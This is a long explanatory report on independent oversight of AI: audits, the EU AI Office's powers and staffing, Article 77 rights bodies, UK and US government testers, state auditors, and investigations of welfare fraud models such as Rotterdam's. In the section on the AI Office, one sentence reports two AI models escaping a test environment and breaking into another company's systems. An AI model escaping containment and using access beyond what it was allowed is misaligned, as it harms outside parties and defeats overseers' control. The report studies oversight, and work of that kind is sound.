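# Independent oversight of AI: what government, civil society, universities and professional bodies can check, and what they lack

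## What is independent oversight of AI, and what does it need?

Independent oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people who do not build, sell or run AI systems check them, and can reach a judgement and publish it without the owner's consent. Regulators and state auditors do some of this work, and journalists, campaign groups, university researchers, professional bodies and specialist testing organisations do much of the rest. The systems range from simple statistical scores that help a council decide whose benefit claim to investigate to the general-purpose models behind chatbots and software agents.

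Independent oversight of AI developed with little help from legislation. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, credit academics, reporters, civil society groups and specialised law firms with uncovering biased results in tenant screening, child welfare, hiring, online advertising and criminal justice. Lawsuits, congressional hearings and redesigned products followed some of these findings. Much of this work consists of audits, which systematically test an AI system, or an organisation's handling of it, against a stated claim or standard. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, points out that auditors produce information, which somebody else has to understand and act on. Oversight can therefore be seen as a series of steps, any of which can fail.

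### The chain of steps

Oversight requires someone to learn that a system exists, get evidence about it, test it, judge the results, publish them, and take the findings to a body that can demand an answer or impose a consequence. In an invented example, a city buys fraud-scoring software from a private supplier. The supplier is the developer, which builds the system, and the city is the deployer, which uses it on people. Each year the software ranks the 40,000 households that receive a housing benefit, and city inspectors visit the 2,000 with the highest scores.

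A family visited by an inspector cannot tell from the visit that software chose their address, and if the city publishes no list of the systems it uses, they have no way to find out. Raji and colleagues report that organisations in the United States rarely disclose their use of algorithms. Investigators piece together which ones are in use from procurement disclosures, the notices that federal agencies must issue when they create records on individuals, and databases that journalists compile.

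Suppose a local reporter spots the contract in the council's minutes. She needs the scores, the results of the visits and some facts about the households. The city says the records are confidential, and the supplier says its formula is a trade secret. Without a right of access, she has only a few anecdotes. Raji and colleagues surveyed audit schemes in older fields, from nursing home inspections to company accounts, and found that every one gave auditors some way to get confidential information.

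Suppose a court orders the city to release the data, and a statistician at the local university agrees to help. Of the 40,000 households, 10,000 have a foreign-born head. Inspectors visited 1,000 of these and found fraud in 60. They also visited 1,000 of the other 30,000 and found fraud in 140. They therefore visited 940 of the 10,000 households with a foreign-born head (9.4%) and found no fraud, compared with 860 of the 30,000 others (2.9%). The arithmetic is simple, but somebody has to clean the records, link the files and rule out other explanations, such as family size. To explain the scores, the statistician may also need to examine the model itself. This work takes skills, staff time and money, so a tenants' union with one volunteer and a spreadsheet probably could not do it.

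Visits to foreign-born households found fraud less often (6% of the time, against 14%), which is evidence against any claim by the city that the gap reflects real differences in risk. Showing that the gap is unlawful would take someone who knows discrimination law and can name the rule the city has broken. Raji and colleagues recommend that auditors ask narrow questions of this kind, such as whether an advertising platform violates particular provisions of the US Fair Housing Act, rather than simply whether it is biased. Without a standard, each side can choose the measure that suits it.

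Publishing the finding carries legal risks, because the statistician may have signed a confidentiality agreement to see the supplier's documents, or the supplier may threaten to sue. If the statistician has neither legal protection nor the money to fight in court, the finding goes unpublished.

If the reporter publishes, the city may be embarrassed into changing course, but only a body with legal powers can force it to. On paper, the European Union's AI Act provides such a route. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that citizens can complain to market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, and that EU law protects whistleblowers who report infringements. Once the authorities establish an infringement, their options include corrective action, withdrawal of the system and fines. In a place with no comparable authority, and with courts that hear only individuals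 who can prove their own injury, the investigation may go no further than a newspaper article. When the supplier updates its software, somebody also has to run the whole test again.

*Oversight capacity* is the staff, skills, money, access, legal standing and continuity needed to carry an investigation from start to finish. Some writers define capacity more narrowly. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) uses the word only for staff and finance, and counts competence and access separately. Under either definition, plenty of one resource does not make up for a lack of another. For example, funding does not give a group access to a supplier's files, and a right to see the files is of little use if nobody in the group can understand them.

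### Who controls the evaluation

People call very different arrangements "independent". Internal review, in which a company's own staff examine its product, is the clearest example of a check that is not independent. The staff see more than anyone else can, but Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, give two reasons why that is not enough. Close-knit teams talk themselves out of their doubts, and a company racing its competitors presses its safety staff to narrow the scope of a review or sign it off early. Raji and colleagues cite Google, which they say dismissed researchers on its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, which later became central to the company's plans.

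A company can instead hire an outsider. Auditors call a company's check of its own product a first-party audit, a check by a customer or other contractual partner a second-party audit, and a check by an ostensibly independent body a third-party audit. A company can still control much of a third-party audit. HireVue, which sells software that assesses job applicants, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA. According to Raji and colleagues, ORCAA reviewed the documentation of a single assessment and did not independently evaluate HireVue's data or models. HireVue handled the public announcement of the results, and readers had to sign a non-disclosure agreement to see the report. Raji and colleagues conclude that when the company picks and pays the auditor, sets the scope and access, and faces few obligations afterwards, the audit "may be functionally indistinguishable from first-party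 audit".

Similar questions arise over the most capable general-purpose models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says its member firms carry out third-party assessments "where appropriate", which leaves each firm largely free to decide when to have one. Brundage and colleagues find that developers usually give outsiders access to non-public information through one-off contracts whose terms are seldom public, and that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Evaluations on these terms are still useful. Brundage and colleagues also report that government testers in the United Kingdom and the United States found safety problems in models before release, which the developers then fixed.

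Other evaluators work outside the company's control, such as a reporter with a court order, an academic who tests a public product, or a regulator with a statutory power to inspect. They can speak freely about what they find. But unless they have a legal power to demand more, they mostly rely on public information, which Brundage and colleagues judge too limited to show under what conditions a developer ran its tests or whether it withheld bad results. Investigators without such a power often have to give up some of their freedom to speak in order to see more.

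*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) gives the most demanding recent definition, which is meant to remove that choice. It sets three necessary conditions. Evaluators must be free to use their own judgement about methods and results, and to publish without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their computers and funds. They must be able to run the tests and repeat them. And their institution must last long enough to keep the assessment going. Adan and colleagues stress that an evaluator can meet one of these conditions without the others. In the invented city, the statistician might publish freely but depend on a research grant that runs out in June, while a consultancy on a five-year contract has the staff and the data but may not publish anything. Adan and colleagues use the term *control gap* for cases where people take part in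 an evaluation without authority over its priorities, methods, publication or continuation, and they document this pattern in African projects and in joint tests by governments.

Adan and colleagues' continuity condition matters more for AI than for a bridge, because developers constantly change their models and the surrounding software. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks. But the three conditions set a high bar. A newspaper that exposes a discriminatory score once and never returns to the subject has done something useful, yet it fails the continuity test. The definition is better suited to judging a standing ability to evaluate than the worth of a single investigation. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that their framework leaves out legal protection for auditors, which a reporter would want before publishing.

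### Why government alone may not be enough

The state can compel people to hand over documents, which no newspaper can do, but one problem with leaving all oversight to officials is that governments use AI as well as regulate it. In the invented example, the city itself runs the score. Tech Policy Press' *Where Is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI* gives the examples of a municipal platform that coordinates refuse routes, traffic and repairs, and a benefits system that allocates resources based on predictions. The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to look for welfare fraud. According to HIIG's *Algorithms under scrunity*, a post on the blog of a German internet research institute, SyRI disproportionately affected low-income neighbourhoods and migrant communities, and did years of harm before a court ruled that it violated human rights.

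Regulators are also few, and official testers miss some problems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal measurement agency, regularly tested commercial facial recognition software. Raji and colleagues note that until 2019 it did not measure how error rates differed between demographic groups. It started after the Gender Shades audit, by outside researchers, showed that these differences mattered. For years, the agency had overlooked that the software was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

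Official priorities can change too. In November 2024 a group of governments set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. About a year later, the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) explains that it has refocused on the science of evaluation, and calls third-party evaluators "crucial". This change of focus shows how quickly governments can redefine a mandate that outsiders had come to count on, though it does not prove that the network's members now test less, or less well.

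Researchers disagree about how much of the work to leave to private auditors. Stein and colleagues compared nine audit regimes in high-risk American industries, and found public bodies most involved where information is sensitive, claims are costly to verify, risks are uncertain and third parties could suffer badly. In aviation, officials take a large part in designing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and officials supervise them. Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should themselves carry out the most safety-critical tests of advanced AI, especially those that look inside the model, and could leave much of the rest to private firms under public supervision. They did not measure whether any of the nine regimes worked, so their study does not show which division of labour is best.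 Brundage and colleagues favour a larger role for private auditors because governments may lack the expertise and speed. Several of these researchers work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and would presumably do some of the auditing.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

Political scientists debated the oversight of government agencies long before anyone debated the oversight of AI. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways the US Congress can watch the agencies it has created. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress itself examines a sample of what agencies do, to find and deter violations, as in the annual budget hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and organised groups examine decisions, accuse an agency and seek a remedy. The Congressional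 Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) still uses both terms. Its example of a fire alarm is from 2014, when news media and an inspector general reported long waits at veterans' hospitals and deaths among those waiting, and Congress responded with investigations and a new law.

McCubbins and Schwartz argued that alarms are more efficient for Congress because other people do the watching. A legislature that seems passive may therefore not be neglecting its duty, and agencies may behave better because they expect somebody to complain. In the invented city, a patrol would mean that the city auditor checks a sample of the software in use each year. An alarm would combine a rule requiring the city to tell each household when a score has led to a visit with an office that takes complaints.

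*Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) reviews several known faults of alarms. People complain when an official wrongly refuses them a benefit but keep quiet when the official wrongly grants one, so complaints overrepresent wrongful refusals. When people raise the alarm too often, the authorities learn to ignore it. The paper's own analysis, which concerns elections, adds that an alarm is effective only if its audience can verify it with almost no effort, because otherwise the accused can dismiss it as fake. The evidence on complaints in other fields is mixed. Raji and colleagues cite research in which complaints about nursing homes predicted the results of later inspections, and other research in which residents of low-income and minority areas were less likely to report street problems to the city. If welfare claimants behave like those residents, the people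 most harmed by a fraud score will be among the least likely to complain about it.

A further problem with AI is that the person affected may not know that a system exists, and one family's experience cannot reveal a gap between 9.4% and 2.9%. Somebody has to collect many cases and look for the pattern. A journalist or researcher who does this without waiting for a complaint is running a patrol from outside government, which the two-way contrast leaves out. Outsiders seem to add most through this kind of work.

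### The case against relying on outsiders

The HIIG post, which favours independent "observatories" to monitor AI, concedes that such bodies lack a democratic mandate, that critics can call them technocratic or elitist, and that funders in government or industry may press them to soften their criticism. They also cannot compel anyone to act. They can publicly criticise an institution, but it may face no consequences for ignoring them.

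The mandate objection is weaker against people who only report. A newspaper that prints the city's error rates doesn't decide anyone's benefits, and the council or the court still has to decide what to do. The objection is much stronger where a law lets a private body certify that a system is acceptable, since a company or a court may then treat that body's opinion as settling the matter. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights group, warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people. Companies can also use an outsider's reputation without permission. Raji and colleagues describe how the facial recognition firm Clearview AI, while facing legal action over how it had gathered its photographs, advertised perfect accuracy under a method it attributed to the American Civil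 Liberties Union.

Outside scrutiny may also give the state an excuse to withdraw from oversight. Most advocates of outside evaluation don't want it to replace public rules. The HIIG post describes observatories as a complement to regulation, and Brundage and colleagues say the same of audits, which need a set of standards to audit against and strong incentives for companies to comply. But replacement has had prominent supporters. Raji and colleagues quote the technologist Kai-Fu Lee, who suggested in 2021 that watchdogs and attentive shareholders might work even better than regulation. A government short of money might also treat outside scrutiny as a replacement, even if its advisers intended otherwise. If the invented city closed its audit office because the university was already looking at the algorithms, it would lose a body that could demand the supplier's files, and the statistician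 could again only ask for them.

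## How much can public regulators and watchdogs check on their own?

Public bodies can demand documents that outsiders can only request, but many have few staff who can examine them. The European Union is a good place to compare powers with staffing. Its officials gained broad powers over the most capable AI models in August 2026, and journalists, think tanks and members of the European Parliament have been counting the staff who will use those powers.

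### What the EU's AI Office can demand

The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. Developers of these models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now do so using three powers, which *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes as a sequence.

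The office starts by requiring a developer to hand over papers, such as technical documentation and summaries of training data. If these are not enough, or if the office's panel of independent scientists formally warns of a large-scale risk, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts from the panel to do so. To do this, it can demand technical access to the model, including its source code. It can then order the developer to comply with the law, reduce a risk or, in extreme cases, withdraw the model from the European market. The Commission can also accept promises from a developer and make them binding. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

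Some models and events fall outside these powers for now. Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The powers also largely exclude what a company does before it releases a model. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation that found it unclear whether the office could act on the breach, because most pre-release tests are exempt. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the incident from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

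The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their additional duties. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. Christoph had argued in May that an early round of requests would set a routine and expose gaps before they became accepted practice, while waiting for a specific failure would make the office look reactive. The August requests are closer to the early round Christoph described. But they test whether a company has its paperwork in order, and a developer could pass with a model that nobody outside the company has examined.

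Fines may take much longer. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of starting to enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and later against TikTok, Meta and others. Christoph notes that none of these early cases led to a fine in the first year. But he thinks platforms took the law more seriously once they saw the Commission asking questions and publishing preliminary findings.

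### Who does the work in Brussels

Days before the powers took effect, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office employed more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The figures of 36 and over 40 probably describe the same unit, counted on different days or in different ways.

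A fairer count of the enforcers would include the unit that handles regulation and compliance. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* puts the two units' combined staff at 71, with about 40 more posts expected during 2027. Similarly, McNeil (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* that the office is adding 38 people to monitor AI companies.

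Several groups want far more staff. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a short Czech news item, attributes the same target to an open letter from eight think tanks. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has asked for at least 200 in the compliance and safety units alone, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. If the Commission fills every new post and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people in 2027, or 69% of the lower target and 56% of the higher one. Both targets are estimates by people who want stronger enforcement, and nobody yet knows how many evaluations the office will need to run each year.

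The office's workload is growing. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act. The office now has sole charge of most AI products whose maker also built the underlying model, and of AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. ChatGPT, which the Commission has designated a very large search engine, belongs in both groups. When a national authority asks the office to act on one of these products, the office has four months to say whether it will. The regulation's preamble says the Commission "should allocate adequate human, financial and technical resources" to the office, but leaves the amount to the normal budget process.

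The office also relies on outside experts. In June 2026 the Commission appointed 60 independent experts to a Scientific Panel for two years, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The Commission has since recruited a lead scientific adviser from the University of Oxford. Christoph warns that few independent evaluators anywhere are qualified to assess the most advanced models, so the panel cannot fully make up for the office's small staff.

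Other outsiders can report problems. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a complaint form for the public, a confidential channel for people who work with AI developers, and a channel for companies that build products on someone else's model.

### National authorities and the postponed rules

The AI Act leaves most AI systems to national regulators, including the benefit scores and hiring tools that affect people most directly. Each of the 27 member states had to name a single point of contact for its market surveillance authorities by 2 August 2025. By March 2026 only eight had told the Commission they had done so, according to a European Parliament briefing that Gao cites. Some of the other 19 may still have named some of their regulators, but many governments were at least seven months late with a simple administrative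 step.

Governments' delay in setting up their watchdogs helped make the case for postponing the strictest duties those watchdogs would enforce under the Act. These duties apply to two groups of "high-risk" systems. The first covers sensitive uses, such as deciding on public benefits, screening job applicants and policing. The second covers AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices. The duties were due to start in August 2026 for sensitive uses and in August 2027 for products. In the amending law, the Parliament and Council moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The main reasons they gave were that technical standards and the national authorities were late.

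Some systems will be exempt for longer. For example, a hiring tool already on the market when the duties begin does not have to meet them unless its design changes significantly. New copies of the same tool are also exempt.

### How Article 77 works

Most market surveillance authorities have a background in product safety, and few specialise in discrimination or children's rights. The EU AI Act therefore gives a role to fundamental rights bodies, such as equality bodies, ombudsmen, human rights institutions and data protection authorities. Article 77 sets out what they can request.

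In the invented city whose software ranks housing benefit claimants, suppose that the national equality body suspects discrimination against foreign-born households. It would proceed as follows:

1. The equality body checks that it is on its government's public list of Article 77 bodies. Member states had to publish these lists by 2 November 2024.
2. It asks the market surveillance authority for information or documentation about the software that exists because of the AI Act. It has to need the material for its legal mandate, which here is to enforce equality law.
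3. The authority must provide the material without undue delay. If it does not have the papers, it must ask the supplier or the city for them where necessary. They have to arrive in accessible language and in a machine-readable format.
4. If the papers do not settle whether the city broke equality law, the equality body can send the authority a reasoned request for a technical test of the software.
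5. The authority organises the test within a reasonable time and closely involves the equality body, which must treat whatever it obtains as confidential under the Act.

The authority, rather than the equality body, tests the software, and the Act sets no fixed deadline for providing the papers or running the test. The confidentiality duty also limits what the equality body can tell the public, so even a successful request may not produce evidence that a journalist or a claimant's lawyer can read.

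Until July 2026, Article 77 bodies had a right to documents about high-risk systems and only had to tell the market surveillance authority that they had requested them. The Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC), itself an Article 77 body, read this as a right to approach companies directly. *Observations on the draft revised Interpretative Note* (2025), a letter from IHREC to the Irish government, warned that sending every request through the authority would make it a gatekeeper. IHREC expected delays, filtered information and more work for authorities that were already stretched.

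The amendment also widened the right by removing its limit to high-risk systems, which IHREC welcomed, and by explicitly requiring the authority to hand material over. According to the preamble, the bodies keep any power they have under other laws to question companies directly. The change will therefore hurt some bodies more than others. A data protection authority with strong inspection powers may hardly be affected, but an ombudsman with no power over private companies will depend on a regulator's cooperation.

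Technical files are of little use if a human rights lawyer cannot understand them, so IHREC asked for guidance that would treat such files as insufficient, which would allow a test. It also wanted maximum response times and a duty on authorities to warn rights bodies before deciding whether a company had broken the rules.

In the short term, the postponement of the high-risk rules matters more than any of this. Article 77 bodies have been able to make requests since August 2026, but the duty to write most of the technical documentation for benefit scores and hiring tools does not start until December 2027. Until then, the authority may have nothing to give an equality body that asks. The right to request a test is probably of little use before then too, because it applies only to high-risk systems. In the meantime, the bodies can request documents that exist because of rules already in force,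 such as the Act's bans on certain uses of AI.

### Rights bodies without new money

In 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, asked Ireland's nine Article 77 bodies whether they had received extra resources for the work. Irish Legal News' *No additional funding provided to bodies gaining AI regulation powers* lists the nine, which range from the Ombudsman for Children to the Environmental Protection Agency. Seven replied that they had received none, and some of them had heard that the government did not intend to provide any. The electoral commission and the Data Protection Commission did not reply. The missing reply from the Data Protection Commission is an important gap because the campaign group believed that no other body among the nine had expertise in AI.

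Law Society Gazette's *More resources needed for AI regulators* (2025) dates the survey to July 2025, more than a year before the powers began, so some of the bodies may have received money since. The seven replies also came from one country, so they are weak evidence about the other 26 countries.

Evidence from the rest of the EU supports this, although it is less specific to AI. In *The contribution of national fundamental rights bodies* (2026), submitted to the Commission in June and based on material from 2020 to 2026, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) found that many national human rights institutions, equality bodies and ombudsmen persistently lack resources, often because governments had given them more tasks without more money. FRA named AI regulation as one of the areas where EU law increasingly relies on these bodies, and asked for sufficient funding with each new task.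 Belgium's federal government had agreed in 2025 to cut the budget of the equality body Unia by 25%.

Some of the problems FRA describes would remain even with more money. Authorities can ignore recommendations from human rights institutions and ombudsmen because formal procedures rarely oblige them to respond. Recent EU directives do let equality bodies ask public authorities what they have done about a recommendation, but few people know these bodies exist, so they receive fewer complaints. Human rights institutions also vary in their independence. Six member states have none that fully meets the Paris Principles, the international standard for such bodies, and Hungary's has lost its top rating. FRA also reports that more institutions across the EU now fully meet the standard.

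### Government testers in London and Washington

The United Kingdom and the United States took a different approach from the EU. Each set up a government institute to test advanced models, without at first giving it the legal power to demand access to them. Such an institute can hire specialists and build skills before a legislature agrees on rules, but its access depends on the companies' consent.

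The UK's AI Security Institute opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its current name in February 2025. It started with £100 million, more than double the €46.5 million behind the EU's AI Office, according to figures Transformer quotes from the Center for Future Generations, a think tank. The AI Office has stronger legal powers, but Transformer found that it lost at least two staff to the better-funded British institute in 2025.

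The American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, began as the US AI Safety Institute. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, and that June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick made it industry's main contact in government for voluntary testing and also assigned it to assess foreign AI systems.

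Both institutes have published some of their work. In late 2024 they published joint reports on an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model, which they had tested before the models' release under agreements with the companies. CAISI's best-known publication of 2025 was a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Other researchers can check the methods in published reports, but they can't learn from them which tests stayed private or who made that choice.

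Neither institute is independent of its government. The British one is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and its budget and remit depend on ministers. A November 2026 report described the staff of CAISI, the American institute, as answering to the White House. That arrangement could help technical findings reach decision-makers faster, but it could also make it harder for the centre to publish a result that embarrasses the administration or a company it favours. Adan and colleagues treat freedom to publish as a condition of independence, and a government tester can lack that freedom even if developers have no influence over its work.

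### State auditors

Supreme audit institutions, the independent auditors of public spending and administration, are better protected from ministers. They usually report to parliament, choose many of their own subjects and have a legal right to see government records. They can therefore examine an agency's algorithm without waiting for a complaint or an AI law.

In 2022, the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms used by Dutch public bodies. It checked them against basic requirements it had drawn up earlier, covering matters such as who is responsible for the system, the quality of the model and its data, privacy and computer security. Three of the nine met all the requirements. The other six did not, which exposed the government to risks such as biased results, poor control over performance and unauthorised access to data. The police, for example, had not checked for bias in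 the system they used to predict where crimes would happen.

The audit is more than four years old and covered only nine algorithms, too few to estimate a failure rate for the Dutch government as a whole. But it shows what a general audit office could do with its ordinary powers. Auditors could answer many of its questions, such as whether an agency had assigned responsibility for a system or tested it for bias, without examining the model's inner workings. An audit office that already examines computer systems and accounts could ask other agencies the same questions.

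State auditors have more trouble when the evidence lies in a system that a private company helped to build. In 2013 Michigan introduced software called MiDAS to run its unemployment insurance and detect fraud. The state later reviewed about 22,000 fraud findings that the software had made without human involvement, and concluded that 93% were wrong. People had lost benefits and faced heavy penalties because of these findings. Escher, Banovic and Green (2026) describe how Michigan's auditor general failed to get usable data on the unemployment system, which the state ran with an outside supplier.

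An auditor's right to government records covers only what the government can produce. If an agency cannot extract its own decisions from a supplier's software in a form that can be analysed, the auditor can check little more than a reporter whose request the agency has refused. The agency can prevent this most easily when it buys the system, by requiring the supplier to record each decision and export the records to auditors on request. After the contract is signed, the same access may cost extra or require a lawsuit.

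## How do civil society groups and journalists investigate AI in use?

Michigan's auditor general could not get usable data despite having a legal right to state records. Journalists and campaign groups have fewer rights. They build a case from complaints, contracts, official reports and whatever an agency agrees to release, and they often lack much of the evidence they need. Many of the best-documented investigations concern systems that score people for welfare fraud. Public bodies run these systems, so freedom of information laws apply.

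### Spotting a pattern

People who help others with benefits, housing or immigration are often among the first to see the effects of a new system. The British civic technology charity mySociety discussed this at a roundtable in July 2026. Its *What do we need to better understand government use of AI?* describes how 20 domestic violence charities each reported one instance of a new trend. Together, the reports revealed a recurring problem and suggested a solution, which no charity could have found alone.

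Caseworkers may not know that software is involved, because a new system may first appear as an unexplained decision, an extra administrative hurdle or a slightly worse service. Sometimes, though, clients' letters are enough to show what has gone wrong. Australia's Robodebt scheme compared people's annual tax records with their fortnightly welfare payments by averaging their income over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and nothing in the other six would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, so benefits they had properly claimed while out of work looked like an overpayment. Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that it did not fit the legislation. According to ICAAD, a human rights organisation, it ended in 2019 only after Victoria Legal Aid, a public legal service, challenged it in court.

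Some groups help claimants gather evidence themselves. The French website Espace de droits, run by three organisations including the claimants' group Changer de Cap, gives people tools to appeal against decisions, ask for explanations and obtain their data. A benefits office's reply may be the first document an investigator sees that mentions a score.

### Searching registers and contracts

The next step is to find out which system is in use and who supplied it. Procurement notices, court cases, policy documents and impact assessments contain clues. Some governments also keep public registers of the algorithms they use. In the United Kingdom, public bodies describe their tools in a common format, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, and the government publishes the records on a central website. *Good decision-making*, an article in the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, says the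 standard is now mandatory for all government departments.

One entry, *Universal Credit Advances Model* from the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), covers a model the department uses on Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes. New claimants can ask for an advance before their first payment, and the model scores these requests for fraud risk. The entry explains what the model does and identifies the team responsible, so an investigator can send a precise request to the right office without months of guessing.

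But mySociety warns that not every relevant system appears in the register. Counting the entries would not show how many are missing, because there is no complete list to compare them with. Public bodies may not know about some uses, such as staff drafting letters with a chatbot. Officials can also leave a tool out because they do not think of it as AI or as important. The roundtable discussed transcription software in social care, which looks like an office aid but produces a record that somebody may later use to make a decision about a child.

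Participants disagreed about whether the main problem was missing information or a failure to use what was already public. mySociety's answer is to separate several problems that people tend to lump together as a need for "more data":

- *Nobody has collected the information.* France's family benefits fund confirmed to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, that it had never audited its fraud model for bias. At that point, no disclosure law could have produced the results.
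- *A public body has the information but does not publish it.* A request or a lawsuit may get it released.
- *A private supplier holds it.* The public body may have nothing to hand over unless its contract gives it a right to the records.
- *It is public but scattered.* Someone has to find the contract, the impact assessment and the court papers and work out that they describe the same system.
- *It comes without context.* A supplier may advertise software as "98% accurate" without explaining what it tested or who suffers from the mistakes. If 1% of claims were fraudulent, software that never flagged anyone would be 99% accurate.

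mySociety adds that civil society lacks ways to collate evidence of harm and use it. A better register would help with the scattered information, and possibly with the unpublished information, but it cannot supply a bias test that nobody has run.

### Asking for records

Freedom of information laws let people request documents from public bodies, which can refuse for reasons such as privacy, commercial secrecy or the prevention of crime. Welfare agencies often argue that disclosure would help fraudsters. Lighthouse Reports (2023) sent more than 100 requests across a dozen countries for its series on welfare algorithms. It appealed against refusals in many of those countries, and in Ireland it had to spend some of its limited funds on fees.

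Information that a government department refuses to give a civil society group can still come out through an official audit. The Public Law Project, a British legal charity, had made many requests about the use of automation at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) and been refused details. In July 2022 the National Audit Office, the UK's state auditor, which had access the charity lacked, confirmed in a report on the DWP's accounts that the department was using machine learning to detect fraud in Universal Credit. The charity knew why the disclosure mattered, and its *DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments* describes it as the first confirmation.

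The charity later obtained an 11-page internal "fairness analysis" of the model from February 2024. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that the department had found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, but had "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment". A parliamentary committee then drew on the charity's evidence in concluding that the department had not done enough to understand the effects of machine learning. In response, the department promised to publish its bias analysis, according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems, says committee*. It has since published the analysis for the year to March 2025 as *Fairness assessment including statistical analysis of the Universal Credit advances machine learning*.

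The new figures also help outsiders assess whether the model is worth using. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reported that the model correctly flagged about 2,300 claims a year that the department then rejected, equivalent to less than 0.2% of the 1.4 million advances it paid in 2024–25. Nobody outside the department could have made this comparison in 2022. It doesn't settle whether the tool is proportionate, since fraud is rare and each case may be costly.

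The campaign has had less success in changing how officials judge the model. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens living in the UK, looked into the concerns about nationality and sought assurances from the department. Its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) records that the IMA closed the matter in August 2026 without further action.

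### Testing the Rotterdam model

With enough material, journalists and civil society groups can test a system themselves. The Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model, built with help from the consultancy Accenture, to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules. It selected an average of about 1,000 of them for investigation each year. Some only had to show bank statements or proof of address, but investigators visited others at home and reportedly counted toothbrushes to see who lived there.

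*Suspicion Machines Methodology* (Braun, Constantaras and colleagues) describes how Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years getting the material it needed. Rotterdam answered the first request with the source code used to train the model, a list of its variables, evaluations of its performance and a handbook for data scientists. After months of negotiation, it also released the trained model, which the reporters could run on their own computers. It refused to release the training data on privacy grounds and sent charts of each variable instead. The reporters found the training data in the code behind the charts, where the city had left it by accident. The records contained no names, phone numbers or postcodes. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) notes that most municipalities are much less forthcoming.

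The model used 315 variables, including age, languages spoken and caseworkers' comments on a person's appearance. It ran each person's data through 500 decision trees and combined the results into a score between 0 and 1. Each tree was a short series of questions that corrected errors left by the trees before it.

Braun and colleagues first compared how often the model put different groups in the top tenth of scores. *Statistical parity* holds when the groups are equally likely to be in that top tenth, so that P(high risk | woman) = P(high risk | man). But a gap between women and men could come from another difference, such as the women being younger. So the reporters also made two copies of the data, set everyone's gender to male in one and female in the other, and ran both through the model. Since nothing else differed between the copies, any difference in the scores came from the gender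 variable.

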